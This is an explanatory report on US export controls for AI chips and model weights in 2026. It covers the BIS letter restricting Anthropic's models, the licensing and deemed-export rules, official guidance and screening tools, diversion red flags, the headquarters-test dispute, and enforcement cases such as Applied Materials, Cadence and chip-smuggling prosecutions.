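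Commerce could in theory have used 4E091, which was still in the regulations in June. But that would have meant enforcing a rule the administration had publicly disowned, and 4E091 covered only model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which also ended the restrictions Legion wanted the court to block. Mayer Brown describes a narrow reading of the letter, in which BIS was dealing with unusually dangerous hacking abilities, and a broad one, in which any company that lets foreigners use its AI products over the internet could need a licence. Other AI companies still have to allow for both readings.

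### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. It told officials to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency was to develop the framework, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The order stated that nothing in the section on the framework authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

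*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had made the argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The government forced one company to withdraw its models. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. On this view, a developer that has seen a competitor lose its main product overnight is not really free to refuse a government request.

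A remark Kessler made to Congress a month after the June letter makes it much harder to describe the framework as purely voluntary. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. A separate Just Security article noted that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system by executive order without authority from a statute, but the June letter did cite a statute. The administration can still point to the text of its order. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, and Commerce lifted the restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days.

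Conner's evidence is two companies in one summer, which is thin for a claim about a whole system, and Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. An applicant for a chip licence can read the thresholds and review policy in the EAR, but the administration had not published its framework for models by mid-October, though it reportedly finished it in early August. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models the framework covered. A developer can leave 30 days before a launch for government testing but has no published standard to test its own model against beforehand.

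### What the rules mean for foreign staff and overseas offices

Suppose a laboratory has its headquarters in California, offices in London and Singapore, and engineers from India and China. It trains large models and is designing its own AI chip, which will exceed the 3A090 thresholds. The table covers cases where BIS has not sent the laboratory a letter and the activity involves no forbidden user or use, except in the last row.

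| What the laboratory does | Licence needed in December 2026? |
| --- | --- |
| Copies unpublished model weights to London | No |
| Lets an Indian engineer in California work on those weights | No |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | No, and the published weights are outside the EAR |
| Sends design files for the chip to its Singapore office | Yes, unless the exclusion for American companies applies |
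| Sends the same files to a contractor in Shanghai | Yes |
| Has an American in London help a Chinese military-intelligence agency train a model | Yes |

A letter could change the first two answers immediately. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use either model without a licence, even to repair the safeguards the government was worried about. A laboratory can prepare by recording which employees have access to its weights and which of them are neither U.S. citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control of this kind would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad. A letter to a developer that publishes its weights would have little effect unless it arrived before the release.

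Chip designs are more tightly controlled than models. The licence requirements for advanced chips extend to related software and technology, and since November 2026 this has included transfers to Singapore and the four other newly named countries. The California laboratory may be able to use the exclusion for companies with an American parent if it files the required reports. If a British laboratory with the same two offices had design files subject to the EAR, it could not use that exclusion.

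Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" and can require a licence, even when the files stay in California. An engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign national, but one with a green card does not. Someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen normally counts as Canadian. If a firm's London office shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, that can be a "deemed reexport" to China. A laboratory that sponsors an engineer for an H-1B work visa must state on the petition whether it needs an export licence for the technology the engineer will see.

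In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted deemed exports from its licence requirement for technology related to 3A090 chips. It amended the same section in November 2026, so a laboratory should check the current wording. Other entries do apply to employees. In September 2024 BIS introduced some deemed-export requirements for technology used to develop or produce integrated circuits, including chips with the newest type of transistor. A team working closely with a foundry on its latest process could therefore need a licence for a Chinese engineer, even though the same engineer could train models on the finished chips without one.

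The 2018 Act also lets the government regulate certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons, according to GAO, the auditing office of the U.S. Congress. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, U.S. persons need a licence to support work on weapons of mass destruction, or military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes doing a job or providing a service that the person knows may help. The rule can apply even when no American product is involved. It covers U.S. citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so it would apply to an American engineer in a London office but not to a British colleague.

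In a policy statement on 13 May 2025, BIS warned that training AI models for companies headquartered in the D:5 countries or Macau could assist military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A licence may be necessary if a seller supplies advanced chips to a cloud provider, or a U.S. person helps with the training, knowing that the model is for one of those purposes. The same can apply when a data centre starts using chips it already owns for such training.

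Unlike the November 2026 control on rented chips, the statement has no computing threshold. The statement does not require the California laboratory to apply for a licence to help a Shanghai retailer adapt a model to answer customers' questions. But if the laboratory learns that the retailer is passing the model to a military-intelligence agency, the American staff on the project need a licence to continue, even if the job uses only eight chips.

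## What the official guidance says and where it is collected

BIS explains the chip rules in many documents besides the regulations. To sell one batch of AI servers, a company may need a question-and-answer page, a BIS notice, a guide to spotting smugglers, and a list of restricted parties that another agency runs. Most of these are on BIS's website and are easy to open once a company knows they exist, but it is hard to find out which ones apply to a particular sale.

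### What BIS's website gathers

Readers can start with BIS's *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* page, which listed nearly fifty topics in August 2026, most with a year beside them. Advanced Computing was the only topic marked 2026. The encryption guidance was from 2017, and the guidance on the order in which to read the control list was from 2016.

Some of these dates are a problem for AI chips, although an old answer can still be correct if the rule it explains hasn't changed. The topic on China and Hong Kong is marked 2021, before any of the current chip controls. The one on Validated End Users is marked 2017, seven years before BIS opened that programme to data centres. A company with a customer in Shanghai would do better to look under "Advanced Computing" than under "China and Hong Kong".

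The newest documents were on the home page instead. In early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a notice there about the November rule, with links to its text, a set of FAQs and the "Exclusion Note" instructions. The FAQs are the first place to look for BIS's view on points the rule leaves unclear, such as how to add up the computing power of several Chinese-owned customers. The instructions cover the reports that sellers file to use the exclusion for American companies. A seller should keep a dated copy of the version it followed, because it may otherwise be unable to show three years later that its report met the requirements at the time.

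A keyword search can miss documents because BIS's earlier guidance uses "AI" and "advanced computing", while the November notice uses "SI". Searching for the code 3A090 is safer than searching for either abbreviation.

BIS's FAQs are most useful on narrow technical questions. For example, the word "area" alone does not make clear how to measure a chip with several layers, so BIS explained the method in the FAQs on its October 2023 rule. The designer counts every layer of logic but leaves out high-bandwidth memory, because it is not logic. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and two stacked layers of logic of 400 square millimetres each therefore has a performance density of 5.0 and falls under 3A090.b. If only one layer counted, the density would be 10 and the chip would fall under the stricter 3A090.a.

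### Tools for classifying a product

According to BIS's *Classify your item*, a company can find a product's ECCN by asking the manufacturer, working out the code itself, or requesting an official classification through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system. Asking the manufacturer is usually quickest for a reseller, but BIS warns that codes change and advises checking the answer against the current control list. A server maker has to do more of the classification itself because it has built a new product around another company's chip.

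Companies that classify their own products can use BIS's *Interactive Commerce Control List*, a searchable version of the list that draws on the online Code of Federal Regulations. The search covers headings and subparagraphs but does not highlight a match inside a subparagraph, so the user has to open the entry and find it. This is inconvenient for the chip entries, where the relevant numbers are several levels down.

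As of June 2026, BIS's *Decision tools* page had three aids. One takes the user through the control list in the right order, and another covers a licence exception for cybersecurity products. The third is a table for deciding whether a foreign-made product, such as one assembled in Taiwan, falls under a foreign direct product rule. None of them helps a seller apply the headquarters test, even though the customer's ownership often decides whether an AI chip needs a licence.

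### The Consolidated Screening List

The U.S. government has made more progress in gathering the names of restricted parties. The *Consolidated Screening List* from the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, merges about a dozen lists from Commerce, State and the Treasury, including the Entity List. It updates automatically at 5 a.m. every day if each agency has supplied a current file. Companies can search it by hand, download it, or connect their order systems to it for free. The search can also find near matches, which helps with Chinese and Russian names that have several English spellings.

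The consequences of a match depend on which list the customer is on. If it is BIS's Denied Persons List, the seller may not make any deal that would breach the denial order. The Unverified List contains parties that BIS could not check in earlier transactions, and a match there is a red flag that the seller has to resolve. One of the Treasury lists concerns investment in the securities of Chinese military-industrial companies, so a match there does not by itself ban the sale of a server. The International Trade Administration tells users to investigate a possible match and then check the Federal Register and the responsible agency's own list before they act.

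A buyer can need a licence even if a search of the screening list finds no match. The list contains parties that the government has named, and most Chinese companies are not on it. If an online retailer in Shanghai opens a subsidiary in Singapore, a search may find neither company, yet the subsidiary still needs a licence to buy an H200 because its parent is in China. A company that relies only on screening software will therefore miss the most common reason a buyer outside China needs a licence for AI chips.

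### The National SI Center

The Commerce Department is also setting up a National SI Center in San Francisco. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* page calls it the "primary national gateway" for American AI exporters. The department's export specialists will work there with colleagues in other American cities and commercial officers abroad. They will introduce companies to "trusted foreign buyers" and help them find government resources. These services are useful, especially to a small company that has never sold abroad and has no embassy contacts.

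The International Trade Administration does not offer product classifications, licence decisions or interpretations of the chip rules on that page, because those remain BIS's job. An American server maker could therefore meet a Malaysian customer through one part of the Commerce Department and then need a licence from another to deliver the servers. The centre's staff cannot grant that licence, but they could save time by warning the company early that it will need one.

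Under the separate American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose complete packages of hardware, data storage, models and applications for foreign customers. Approved groups get faster reviews of their export licence applications and priority for federal credit, according to Mondaq's *US Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The U.S. Department of Commerce also plans to let companies form a group in response to a single export deal. A faster review can help a data centre open on schedule, but officials can still refuse the licence.

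The International Trade Administration's website also has a chatbot for exporters. It draws only on the site's general export pages and cannot answer questions about a particular company's product, so for the chip rules it can at best help users find a page. The agency tells users not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal advice and warns that bad advice from it "would not be a defense" to a violation.

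### Official portals abroad

In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission publishes the common list of dual-use goods and guidance on compliance, but leaves licences and any extra controls to the member states. A Dutch exporter of chipmaking equipment who read only the EU list could therefore miss the Dutch restrictions.

Britain has one licensing authority and puts most of its material on the government's common website. It has offered a search tool for the control list and another for open general licences, which are standing permissions that many companies can use. In the second tool, an exporter enters a product's control code and destination and gets a list of open licences that may fit. This matches how exporters think about a sale better than BIS's separate tools do, though the exporter must still read the conditions of any licence listed.

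Japan's economy ministry publishes a table of controlled goods and technologies, and a list of foreign end users that shows which kinds of weapons each organisation may be working on. Knowing the kind of weapon helps an exporter decide what to ask. For example, a Japanese company selling vacuum pumps to a university would ask different questions about a missile programme than about a biological weapons programme.

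These portals cover only their own countries' laws. A Japanese company that resells H200 servers abroad also has to use the American documents, which are mostly in English.

### What legal force guidance has

The regulations, and the licences and orders that BIS issues under them, determine what a company must do. A letter from BIS to one company can also bind that company, as Anthropic found in June 2026. FAQs are not binding, and BIS states at the top of its guidance page that the information there creates no rights that a person could enforce in civil, criminal or administrative cases. So a company that relies on an FAQ and turns out to be wrong can't hold BIS to it as it could to the terms of a licence.

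A company can also ask BIS about its own case. In an official classification, BIS tells the company which ECCN describes its product. Each request can cover up to six products. In an advisory opinion, BIS interprets the regulations or tells the company whether it needs a licence for a particular customer and, if so, whether it is likely to get one. The company must supply all the information it has about the parties and the intended use. Even a favourable opinion does not oblige BIS to issue the licence later.

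Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General provisions* (2024), BIS gives a formal classification, opinion or licensing decision only after a proper written submission. One of BIS's export counsellors may point a company to the right section in conversation, but the company has little to rely on if the counsellor misunderstood the question.

BIS publishes only the advisory opinions it thinks may interest the public, sometimes with details removed to protect the company that asked. In May 2026 its *Advisory Opinions* page listed forty, dated from 2003 to September 2023, and none had a title about AI chips. If BIS has privately told one server maker how it applies the headquarters test to a joint venture, that company's competitors have no way of finding out.

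An opinion can also remain on the site after a new rule has changed its practical meaning. The list in May included the January 2009 opinion on cloud computing, which companies relied on when they rented chips to Chinese customers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the November 2026 rule narrowed that position considerably but did not entirely overturn it. A cloud provider that read only the old opinion could wrongly conclude that it had nothing to check.

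The regulations can also mislead readers. In July 2026 the EAR still contained a paragraph under which companies could ask BIS to confirm that an AI model was outside ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights that BIS never enforced. Someone who read only the binding text, and not the non-binding press release, would have prepared for a control that was not in use.

Ignoring guidance can still hurt a company, because many violations depend on what the company knew. Once BIS has published a warning about a type of customer, a seller of AI chips will struggle to argue that it was unaware of the risk. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* made this point about BIS's May 2025 statement on AI training, which may let BIS attribute knowledge to cloud providers in some cases. BIS can therefore use the guidance as evidence against a company, even though the company cannot enforce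 it against BIS. A seller's best defense is a record showing that it made the recommended checks before shipping.

### The May 2025 guidance on diversion

BIS published three guidance documents on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. One was the statement on training models for Chinese companies. The most practical was *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists eleven red flags and seven checks. "Diversion" here means that chips sold to one customer end up with another who could not have got them lawfully. A seller has to use the eleven red flags as well as the longer general list in Part 732 of the EAR.

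Several of the red flags concern a customer that may not be a real business. The customer may have little or no presence online, or the English version of its website may differ suspiciously from the version in another language. Its address may be a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company, or may match or nearly match that of a company on the screening list. It may order far more chips than a person could use and give only a home address. Another red flag is a consignee, such as a bank, mail centre or freight forwarder, that would have no use for a large number of AI chips.

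Other red flags concern where the chips will go and who is behind the order. The seller should be suspicious if it can't find out the final installation address or where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. It is also a red flag if the purchaser is in a country where AI chips need a licence, or if a data centre can't confirm that it has enough electricity, cooling and space for the servers. A site without these, such as a warehouse with an ordinary power connection, could be used to repack the servers rather than run them. The last red flag on the list is a cloud provider that can't or won't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

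Two of the red flags are much less selective. One is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. The other is that the customer received some before then but has bought many more since. Together they cover almost every growing AI business. BIS presumably chose the date because front companies appeared after the controls began, but so did many honest start-ups. A seller can treat these two flags as a reason to look at the customer's history and give more weight to the others, but it can't ignore them.

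BIS recommends these checks, mainly for new customers and for cloud providers outside a group of countries made up largely of American allies:

1. Find out when the customer was incorporated, and in particular whether this was after October 2022.
2. Trace its owners to see whether any party has a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
3. Compare its business with the order.
4. Tell it, before doing business, that the chips are subject to the EAR and where they would need a licence.
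5. Get a signed certificate that names the parties and the intended use and rules out military-intelligence use and weapons of mass destruction.
6. Get written confirmation from the data centre that the user may operate there and that the site can run the servers.
7. Look harder at data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers.

For the sixth check, BIS suggests that suppliers visit the site or use an independent auditor. A visit is expensive for a sale of ten servers in Jakarta, but it can reveal an empty data hall even when a smuggler has signed a false certificate.

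Some of these checks apply to American customers as well. A smuggling network can buy servers in Texas from a seller that thinks the sale is domestic, and then export them.

The November 2026 rule has made parts of this guidance out of date. The notice recommended in the fourth check covers countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so a seller that still uses the 2025 wording would not warn customers about Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The guidance also suggests that cloud providers promise not to give Chinese-owned customers access to chips for training AI models. That promise doesn't cover letting these customers run a finished model, which since November may also require a licence if the provider supplies enough computing power and the customer isn't using it for a recommender system.

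The 10-megawatt threshold is also too high for the new control. An H200 server with eight chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 95 of them, enough to exceed the 12 million TPP threshold in section 744.24, draw a little under 1 megawatt before cooling. A seller that gives extra attention only to sites above 10 megawatts could overlook a data centre that rents a tenth as much computing power but whose supplier still needs a licence.

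### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

The third document warns about Chinese AI chips. According to Miller & Chevalier, it covers chips including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and BIS based it on General Prohibition Ten, which bans going ahead with a transaction despite a known violation.

Huawei is on the Entity List, and a foreign direct product rule can require a licence for a chip that a foreign factory makes for it with American software or equipment. BIS believes that nobody had the necessary licences for the Ascend chips. If so, a violation occurred before the chips left the factory, and a company that knows about the violation may not buy, sell, store, finance, service or use them. This applies even to a company in Kuala Lumpur that has never bought anything from the United States.

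BIS first announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated U.S. export controls, but soon changed the announcement to a warning about the risk of a violation. The softer version fits the evidence better, because a chip's legality depends on how it was designed and produced, and BIS described a violation as likely. The change helps users very little in practice. A Malaysian data centre, for example, would need records from Huawei or the chip's manufacturer to show that a particular chip was lawful, and neither company has much reason to share them.

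A company that goes ahead may face civil or criminal action, or lose its export privileges. Miller & Chevalier adds that a foreign company using the chips, especially to train AI models, could be added to the Entity List or refused export licences. That threat is serious for a data centre that uses both Ascend and Nvidia chips, because it needs BIS's goodwill for its next Nvidia order, but much weaker for a Chinese company that already can't buy Nvidia's best chips.

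The warning is harder to apply to someone who only uses software that runs on Ascend chips. A bank in Jakarta might send questions to a Chinese chatbot without knowing what hardware it runs on. It would be hard to argue that the bank was using a chip in the same way as the data centre, and the bank would also lack the knowledge that General Prohibition Ten requires. Its claim not to know would be weaker if the provider advertised that the service runs on Ascend chips.

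### A year of doubt about the headquarters test

Between May 2025 and May 2026, companies disagreed about whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. The disagreement arose because BIS announced that it would not enforce a rule but did not explain what happened to an older requirement that the rule had moved.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) sets out the history of the headquarters test. From November 2023 the test was in section 744.23 of the EAR and covered all the advanced chips and computers. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part for the ".a" items, such as the H200, into section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS decided not to enforce that requirement.

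A distributor in Singapore could then read the position in two ways. BIS might have set aside only what was new in the Diffusion Rule, in which case a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary still needed a licence. Or BIS might have stopped enforcing the whole worldwide requirement in section 742.6, including the headquarters test for ".a" items. The second reading had the strange result that the subsidiary would have needed a licence for the weaker ".b" chips, because the test for those had stayed where it was, but not for an H200.

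In May 2025 Miller & Chevalier told clients that the controls would return to where they stood in December 2024. This supported the first reading, because the headquarters test was in force then. But the firm described the controls by destination, with strict controls on China and certain other countries, so a client in Singapore would have had to work out for itself how they treated parent companies.

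The status of the announcement was also uncertain. On 12 May 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, determined that BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a "rule", which meant the decision could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress and the head of GAO (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). GAO can't make BIS enforce anything, so Rosenbaum and Levitt, who write for the law firm Holland & Knight, expected little practical effect beyond more confusion.

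Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May. Its author alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies free to get the most advanced chips. On 31 May, BIS released a notice of about a page responding to recent questions about whether the November 2023 requirement still applied to ".a" items. BIS wrote, "The answer is yes." Its decision not to enforce the worldwide requirement covered only sales to companies without a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

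The May notice also left doubt about servers under a ".z" entry, because its answer discussed ".a" items. On 17 June BIS added *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which contains a single question. BIS confirmed that the notice also covered the related ".z" items and correctly pointed out that the notice's second paragraph had already included them, though companies had evidently found this unclear.

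Rosenbaum and Levitt also noted that BIS did not define the "bona fide operators" of data centres that could go on using their chips under the May notice. An operator in Johor that had bought H200s for a Chinese parent during the year of doubt could hardly tell whether it qualified. BIS also referred to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, by which companies report their own violations, so it may have expected that some had made sales they should not have.

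Officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap. BIS said publicly that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. Tech Times, relaying a Bloomberg report, described a dispute within the administration over whether its own policy had left a loophole, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The article gets some details wrong. It puts the gap at nearly eighteen months, when only a little over twelve passed between the two announcements, and it quotes a sentence by Rosenbaum and Levitt as if it came from BIS. It also doesn't give the number of chips or sales.

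BIS has the better case on the law. The EAR always required a licence or an exception for ".a" chips going to any country, including chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary, and BIS's May 2025 announcement did not change that text. That doesn't mean companies had fair warning, because BIS had publicly told them to disregard a licence requirement that was still in the regulations and left them to work out which part still applied. One clarifying sentence from BIS could have kept companies from reading the announcement too generously in June 2025.

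The May notice has become harder to use because it refers to a paragraph of section 742.6 that the November rule later amended to add Malaysia and the four other countries. A reader who follows the reference now will find different text from what BIS was explaining.

### Looking up one sale

Suppose that in December 2026 an American server maker receives an order from a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia for 150 servers containing 1,200 H200 chips. The data centre has already signed a Singaporean tenant that will rent 880 of the chips to train a language model. The tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered in Chengdu, China.

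The server maker would have to work through roughly these documents:

| Question | What to open | Answer for this sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does the EAR classify the server? | Nvidia's classification of the chip, then the Interactive Commerce Control List | 4A090.a or a .z entry |
| Does a shipment to Malaysia need a licence? | Section 742.6, as amended in November | Yes |
| Does the exclusion for American companies apply? | The November rule and the Exclusion Note instructions | No, the data centre and its tenant both have foreign parents |
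| Does the headquarters test apply? | The notice of 31 May 2026 and the FAQ of 17 June | Not to the data centre, but its tenant has a Chinese parent |
| Does the tenant's use need a licence? | Section 744.24 and the November FAQs | Yes, 880 chips have a combined TPP of 13,932,160 |
| Is anyone involved on a restricted list? | The Consolidated Screening List, then the official lists | Depends on the names |
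| Does part-ownership by a listed company matter? | The notice suspending the Affiliates Rule | Not automatically, through 10 January 2027 |
| Are there signs of diversion? | The red flags in Part 732 and the May 2025 guidance | The tenant's parent calls for further questions |
| How does the seller apply? | Part 748 of the EAR and SNAP-R | One application, with full details of the tenant |

The seller has to consult more than a dozen documents and notice how they affect one another. If it read only the May 2026 notice, it might see that the buyer was Malaysian and conclude that the headquarters test did not matter. If it searched only the screening list, it might find nothing. If it read only the rule on Malaysia, it would learn that it needed a licence but not that the tenant gave officials a separate reason to examine the sale.

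If BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) expires before the servers ship, the seller must also find out whether companies on the Entity List own half of the tenant or of any other party. It should ask now, while the data centre still wants the order and has a reason to answer.

BIS's decision is hard to predict from the documents. The seller could point to the presumption of approval for an ordinary Malaysian-owned buyer, but section 744.24 calls for case-by-case review. If officials decide the chips are "for" the tenant, they could also apply the headquarters test and presume denial. BIS did not explain in its May notice whether "for" covers a tenant that rents the chips from their owner. The case for including this tenant is stronger than it would be for one with a few servers, because this tenant will use almost three-quarters of the order.

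Several of the seller's questions are about facts that no official page records. BIS has no public register of ultimate parents. The Singaporean company's filings may lead to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, where the public record stops. The seller also can't look up whether the tenant will really train a language model, or whether the data centre will rent the other 320 chips to a second Chinese-owned customer next year. It has to ask, compare the answers with whatever else it can find, and put them in the application.

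The seller can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion before applying for a licence. Under the EAR, BIS should answer within 30 days, and an opinion on the word "for" could save the seller from making commitments it can't keep. But the seller would have to disclose nearly the same facts as in a licence application, and a favourable opinion would not let it ship. If the sale plainly needs a licence anyway, the seller will usually do better to apply for one and explain the tenant's role in the application.

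## What enforcement cases show

The largest export-control penalties of 2025 and 2026 fell on established American companies that had sold factory equipment and design software to Chinese buyers on the Entity List. Most cases over smuggled AI chips are criminal cases against individuals and small trading companies.

Enforcement cases help show where compliance fails, but they are not a representative sample of exporters. Officials find only some violations and pursue only some of those, so nobody can work out from these cases how often companies break the rules. The cases also leave out companies that checked their customers properly, and what those checks cost.

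### How liability works

BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company meant to break the rules. If a shipment needed a licence and didn't have one, an honest mistake about the product or the customer is usually no defence. Some violations require knowledge, such as dealing in illegally exported goods.

The Justice Department brings the criminal cases, and it has to prove that the breach was wilful. It often adds a smuggling charge. These are the maximum penalties:

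| Type of case | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Civil | For each violation, twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum ($374,474 in the 2025 adjustment for inflation), whichever is greater |
| Criminal, under the 2018 export control act | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation |
| Smuggling | 10 years in prison for a person; a fine of up to twice the gross gain for a company |

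BIS and the Justice Department can investigate the same conduct in parallel. As Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains, a case may start with a BIS visit to a foreign customer, a cargo detained at a port or a tip from an employee. The company may then have to preserve its records, answer subpoenas, make staff available for interviews and sometimes let investigators copy data from its computers.

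If a company reports its own violation in a serious case, BIS's penalty guidelines set the starting point for the fine at up to half the legal maximum, instead of up to the full maximum. The decision to report is still difficult because reporting gives officials evidence they might never have found.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. The company then can't take part in any transaction involving goods, software or technology exported from the United States under the EAR, and other firms may not supply it with such items or service the ones it has. For a company that depends on foreign sales, this can be much worse than a fine.

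Moving business to an unlisted affiliate of a listed customer can worsen a company's legal position. In *When Loopholes Create Liability Pitfalls*, Carlson discusses press reports that American firms did this after BIS listed Inspur, a Chinese server maker, in 2023, and argues that a jury could treat the switch as evidence of intent to evade the law, even if the affiliate was not listed. The warning is relevant again while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, because a sale that looks permissible may still be illegal if the affiliate is a front.

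### Applied Materials: the wrong legal test

Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without the necessary licences. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. BIS (2026) called the penalty the second-highest it had ever imposed. Most of the shipments broke the Entity List rules. One attempted shipment in 2020 came before SMIC was listed but after BIS had told the company by letter that it needed a licence.

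Applied had experience with export controls, having applied for more than 1,100 licences, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. After the letter arrived, it applied for licences to supply SMIC from its Massachusetts factory, but it also moved the last stages of assembly and testing for SMIC's machines to South Korea. Its trade department believed that this work "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products, which would put them outside the EAR if they contained little enough controlled American content.

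"Substantial transformation" is a test from customs law that does not appear in the EAR. BIS concluded that the machines were still American because production had begun in Massachusetts and nearly all the remaining parts, including the foreign-made ones, went to Korea from there. The 25% de minimis allowance applies only to foreign-made products, so Applied should never have reached that step. Its staff had focused on the hours of labour in Korea, which BIS considers irrelevant.

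The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees manually overrode the block whenever a machine passed the "substantial transformation" checklist. The procedure they were following was based on the wrong law. They were also under pressure to ship. SMIC's orders for these machines were worth $112 million to $150 million a year, the licence applications were still pending, and one manager wrote in January 2021 that SMIC had competitors "knocking on their door".

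BIS counted 56 violations involving equipment worth $126,250,150, and the penalty was exactly twice that value, the legal maximum. At the fixed sum per violation, the total would have been about $21 million. BIS did not mention a voluntary disclosure when it announced the settlement, and the size of the penalty suggests that Applied got no credit for one.

Applied must also carry out two audits. BIS imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it as long as the company pays the fine and completes the audits. The possible loss of export privileges probably concerns Applied more than the fine does, because about 90% of its revenue came from abroad, while the fine was about 1% of its revenue in 2022.

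In the order, BIS ruled out foreign origin where the overseas work involved "little or no" content sourced outside the United States, but it didn't say how much would be enough. A manufacturer that buys half its parts in Korea could argue that its case is different, and would be wise to get an advisory opinion before it ships.

A much smaller case shows that a transfer within one country can break the rules. Morrison Foerster reports that a European company paid $1.5 million in January 2026 because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items within China to a factory on the Entity List.

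### Cadence: what the sales staff knew

Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Its compliance staff understood the law correctly but didn't know who the customer was.

The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told employees about the listing the same day. But the company kept supplying the university under another name until September 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

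Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary hid the real customer from colleagues, including the compliance staff. The head of sales in China told people to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". A search for the customer's English alias might have found nothing, but Cadence employees had installed hardware on the university's campus. Sales staff were among those best placed to report the customer's identity, but their commissions gave them a reason not to.

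After Cadence stopped selling to the alias, it agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip company closely tied to the university. BIS (2025) counted two further violations for the software and technology involved. A company that discovers an illegal sale has to be careful about everything it does with those goods afterwards, including transferring them to a party not yet on a list.

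The sales through the alias came to about $45 million. Cadence agreed to nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and more than $95 million in civil penalties. It paid just over $140 million in total because each agency gave it credit for part of what it paid the other. Cadence had not disclosed the matter voluntarily. It got a 20% reduction in the criminal fine for cooperating, but not full credit, because it did not volunteer relevant messages or arrange interviews with some employees in China.

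### Smuggled chips and false customers

Prosecutors in the chip cases describe buyers who lied about who they were and where the goods were going. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the government announced in December 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million of the scheme's funding came from China.

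Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China* reports from court documents that Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without any necessary licence. A signed acknowledgement helps a seller show that it warned the buyer, but it doesn't stop a buyer who intends to lie. The scheme continued even after Commerce agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison. Two other men faced separate charges, which they may contest.

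In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using a Californian company, ALX Solutions, to send AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. ALX should have been easier to spot, because it was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips, failed a BIS check in Singapore, and received payment from companies that were not the stated recipients.

Morrison Foerster points out that many of the alleged schemes match the red flags in BIS's May 2025 guidance. This is to be expected, because BIS had investigated this kind of conduct before it wrote the list. The match does not show whether a seller could use the same signs to catch the next scheme without turning away many honest start-ups.

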